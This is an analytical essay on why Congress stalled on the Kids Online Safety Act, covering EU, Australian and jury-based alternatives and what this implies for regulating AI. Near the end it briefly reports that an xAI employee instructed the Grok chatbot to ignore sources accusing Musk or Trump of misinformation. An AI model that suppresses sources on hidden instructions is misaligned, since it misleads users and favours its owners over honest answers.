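Lobbying surely helped the companies, but its effect is harder to establish. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows Zuckerberg in the Capitol after a meeting in the office of Senate leader John Thune, one day after a jury found Meta liable for harming a young user. Thune controls whether KOSA gets a vote. The photograph is evidence of access, but it doesn't show what the two sides discussed.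 The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* (2026) alleges that Meta was trying to gut the bill from the inside, but the group campaigns against large technology companies. Civil liberties groups opposed KOSA for their own reasons, so the companies' lobbying is not the only possible explanation.

Politicians also need the platforms to reach voters. Biden's campaign joined TikTok in February 2024, and two months later he signed a law to force its sale. Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020, joined it in June 2024, and repeatedly delayed enforcing the law after he returned to office.

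### The Kids Online Safety Act

KOSA avoids much of the fight over political speech by focusing on children and product design. Its central provision is a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Suppose a platform's autoplay feature keeps showing diet videos to a 14-year-old with an eating disorder. Under KOSA, the question would be whether a reasonable company would have designed the feature differently for minors.

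The Senate passed KOSA by 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House leaders never held a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson said he was worried about free speech. The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* explains that a company facing large fines for vaguely defined harms may remove useful material too, such as educational posts about being gay or advice on healthy eating. What counts as reasonable could also change with each administration.

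The KIDS Act, the children's package that the House passed in June 2026, has no duty of care. Roll Call reported that it would require "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation, threats of violence and drug sales, whereas the Senate bill also covers depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Blackburn called the House version "toothless". The Record counted 76 senators who supported including a duty of care, and Blackburn said the White House had also signaled support, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026).

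The two chambers had settled other disputes by then. After negotiations in which bereaved parents played a large part, House leaders agreed to let states pass stricter children's laws. They also accepted that a platform should be responsible for what it ought to know about a user's age, so it could not just believe a ten-year-old who claims to be 13. Both chambers had also passed updates to the 1998 children's privacy law, the Senate unanimously (The Washington Times, 2026), but the House had put its update in the same package as the disputed safety rules.

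The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously on August 5 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Shortly before the election recess, Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, who had voted against the bill in 2024, objected, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Thune could still have scheduled a normal vote, but that would have taken floor time for a bill the House seemed likely to reject. KOSA will expire in early January 2027 unless both chambers agree on a text. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expected Blackburn, the bill's main Republican sponsor, to leave Congress after the midterms.

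The 91 to 3 Senate vote is weak evidence of how close KOSA came to becoming law, because senators could support a popular bill and leave the House to stop it.

### What Europe, Australia and American juries did

The EU passed a general law, the Digital Services Act, in 2022. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their own risks, undergo yearly audits, share data with researchers and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The law has changed some products. In 2024, after the European Commission opened an investigation, TikTok withdrew a feature that rewarded users for watching videos. But the Commission did not issue its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, until December 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms' duties began. There is still little evidence on whether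 the law has made Europeans safer or less polarized.

In November 2024, Australia's parliament passed a simpler rule that bars children under 16 from having accounts on major social media platforms, about a week after the government introduced the bill. The rule took effect in December 2025, and by mid-January platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That exceeds the number of Australian children aged 8 to 15 because many had several accounts. The figure doesn't measure how many children stayed off social media or whether they slept better. Britain has proposed a similar ban. Maeve Walsh of the Online Safety Act Network calls it a "symbolic reset" and argues that regulators could already treat social media harms as product safety failures under existing law (summarized in Tech Policy Press, 2026).

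In the United States, lawyers found a way around Section 230 by arguing that social media companies had designed addictive products, a claim about the companies' own conduct rather than users' posts, as Schwarz (2026) explains in *There's one redesign that could change everything about digital politics*. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. Meta and YouTube, the defendants left after Snap and TikTok settled, have appealed. In New Mexico, a jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta the same month, and in August a judge added $567 million, according to Ortutay and Huamani (2026) in *A look at major lawsuits against Meta, other social media companies*.

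Meta settled with most of the other states on August 26. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion, with $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion for Texas. Of that total, $12.7 billion is certain. Scientific American reported that Meta will pay the other $5.3 billion if YouTube and TikTok accept similar limits and match the money. Meta also agreed to hide like counts from minors and offer them a non-personalized feed, according to Schulze (2026). These design changes may matter more than the payments, because the certain part, spread over ten years, comes to about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year.

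| Measure | Main rule for minors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australian law | No account under 16 | In force since December 2025 |
| New Mexico court order | 90 hours a month on Meta's platforms | Ordered in August 2026; Meta disputes the verdict |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit; no access from midnight to 6 a.m. | Needed court approval when announced |
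| KOSA (Senate) | Duty of care in product design | Not law |
| KIDS Act (House) | "Reasonable policies" against listed harms | Not law |

Florida refused to join the settlement because its attorney general thought it too weak. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of lawsuits by families and school districts continue. Nobody can yet know whether the new limits improve teenagers' health, though the settlement will fund a foundation to study it.

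### Whether waiting was a mistake

The harm from social media is still in dispute. Meta said after the March verdicts that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Meta has an interest in saying so, but some independent research also suggests modest average effects. In an experiment before the 2018 midterms, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the participants' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. A small average can hide serious harm to a few people, and adults may react differently from children. The Los Angeles verdict cannot settle the question either, because the jurors were deciding what had happened to one woman.

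Some of the bills that Congress did not pass could have turned out badly. A 2021 bill by Senator Amy Klobuchar would have made platforms liable for promoting health misinformation during a public health emergency, and let the secretary of health define such misinformation. Since February 2025 that secretary has been Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines. Laws that do pass can also disappoint. Three years after the 2018 sex trafficking law passed, government auditors found that federal prosecutors had used its new criminal offense only once.

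These examples are good reasons not to let officials decide which opinions are false, but they do not justify Congress's failure to require disclosure. In 2021, senators proposed giving independent researchers access to platform data. Without such a law, Americans learned about Instagram's internal research only because an employee leaked it. Congress waited for better evidence but let the companies keep much of it private, which is why the argument about harm has lasted so long.

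### Could Congress repeat this with AI?

Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, argued two days after the November 2026 elections that Democrats could repeat with AI the mistakes made in regulating social media. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarizes the three mistakes he warned about. Democrats might not agree on what "safe" AI means. They might have no fallback plan, although their majority cannot end a Senate filibuster or override a veto alone. And the people who want rules might keep working separately, with more than 800 local groups fighting data centers, parents suing over chatbots, and safety super PACs running their own campaigns.

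Social media is a useful but imperfect comparison for frontier AI. The parties disagreed about whether social media platforms should remove more content or less. On frontier AI, legislators disagree more about how strict the rules should be and whether states may add to them, which is easier to bargain over. That may not be enough to pass a bill. Nearly everyone involved in KOSA wanted to protect children, and it still stalled over one clause. A frontier AI bill could stall over preemption in the same way. Newton's third warning seems slightly overstated, because child-safety and AI safety groups did work together against the moratorium on state AI laws.

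After Congress failed to regulate social media, states and juries eventually provided some of the missing oversight. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute argues that courts are starting to treat chatbots as products too, so AI companies could face similar verdicts (summarized in Tech Policy Press, 2026). But a jury can act only after someone has been harmed and sues. The first big verdicts against Meta came more than four years after Haugen's disclosures, and a lawsuit after a catastrophic loss of control over AI would be of little use.

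### When AI companies own the platforms

Some companies with an interest in AI rules also control platforms where people debate those rules. Meta and Google build frontier models and own Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Elon Musk's xAI bought X in March 2025, so the same business now runs both the Grok chatbot and X's feed.

Platform owners have used this kind of power before. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week to protest a bill that would have made it pay publishers, and the government amended the bill. In 2026 Meta removed ads from lawyers seeking plaintiffs for lawsuits against social media companies, according to a copy of a Verge page on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Platformer reported in 2023 that Musk had engineers greatly increase the reach of his posts. In February 2025 users discovered that someone at xAI had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk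 or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

None of these cases shows that a platform secretly promoted or buried posts about AI regulation. The conservative tilt researchers measured on X concerns politics in general. Musk's open support also failed to get KOSA passed. In December 2024, X helped Blackburn and Blumenthal revise the bill, and Musk endorsed the new version on the platform, but House leaders did not hold a vote.

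Researchers could test the suspicion by comparing how far posts for and against AI rules spread in ranked and chronological feeds, but they would need data that the companies control. The EU requires large platforms to share such data with researchers, and it fined X €120 million partly for failing to do so. American researchers have no comparable right to the data.
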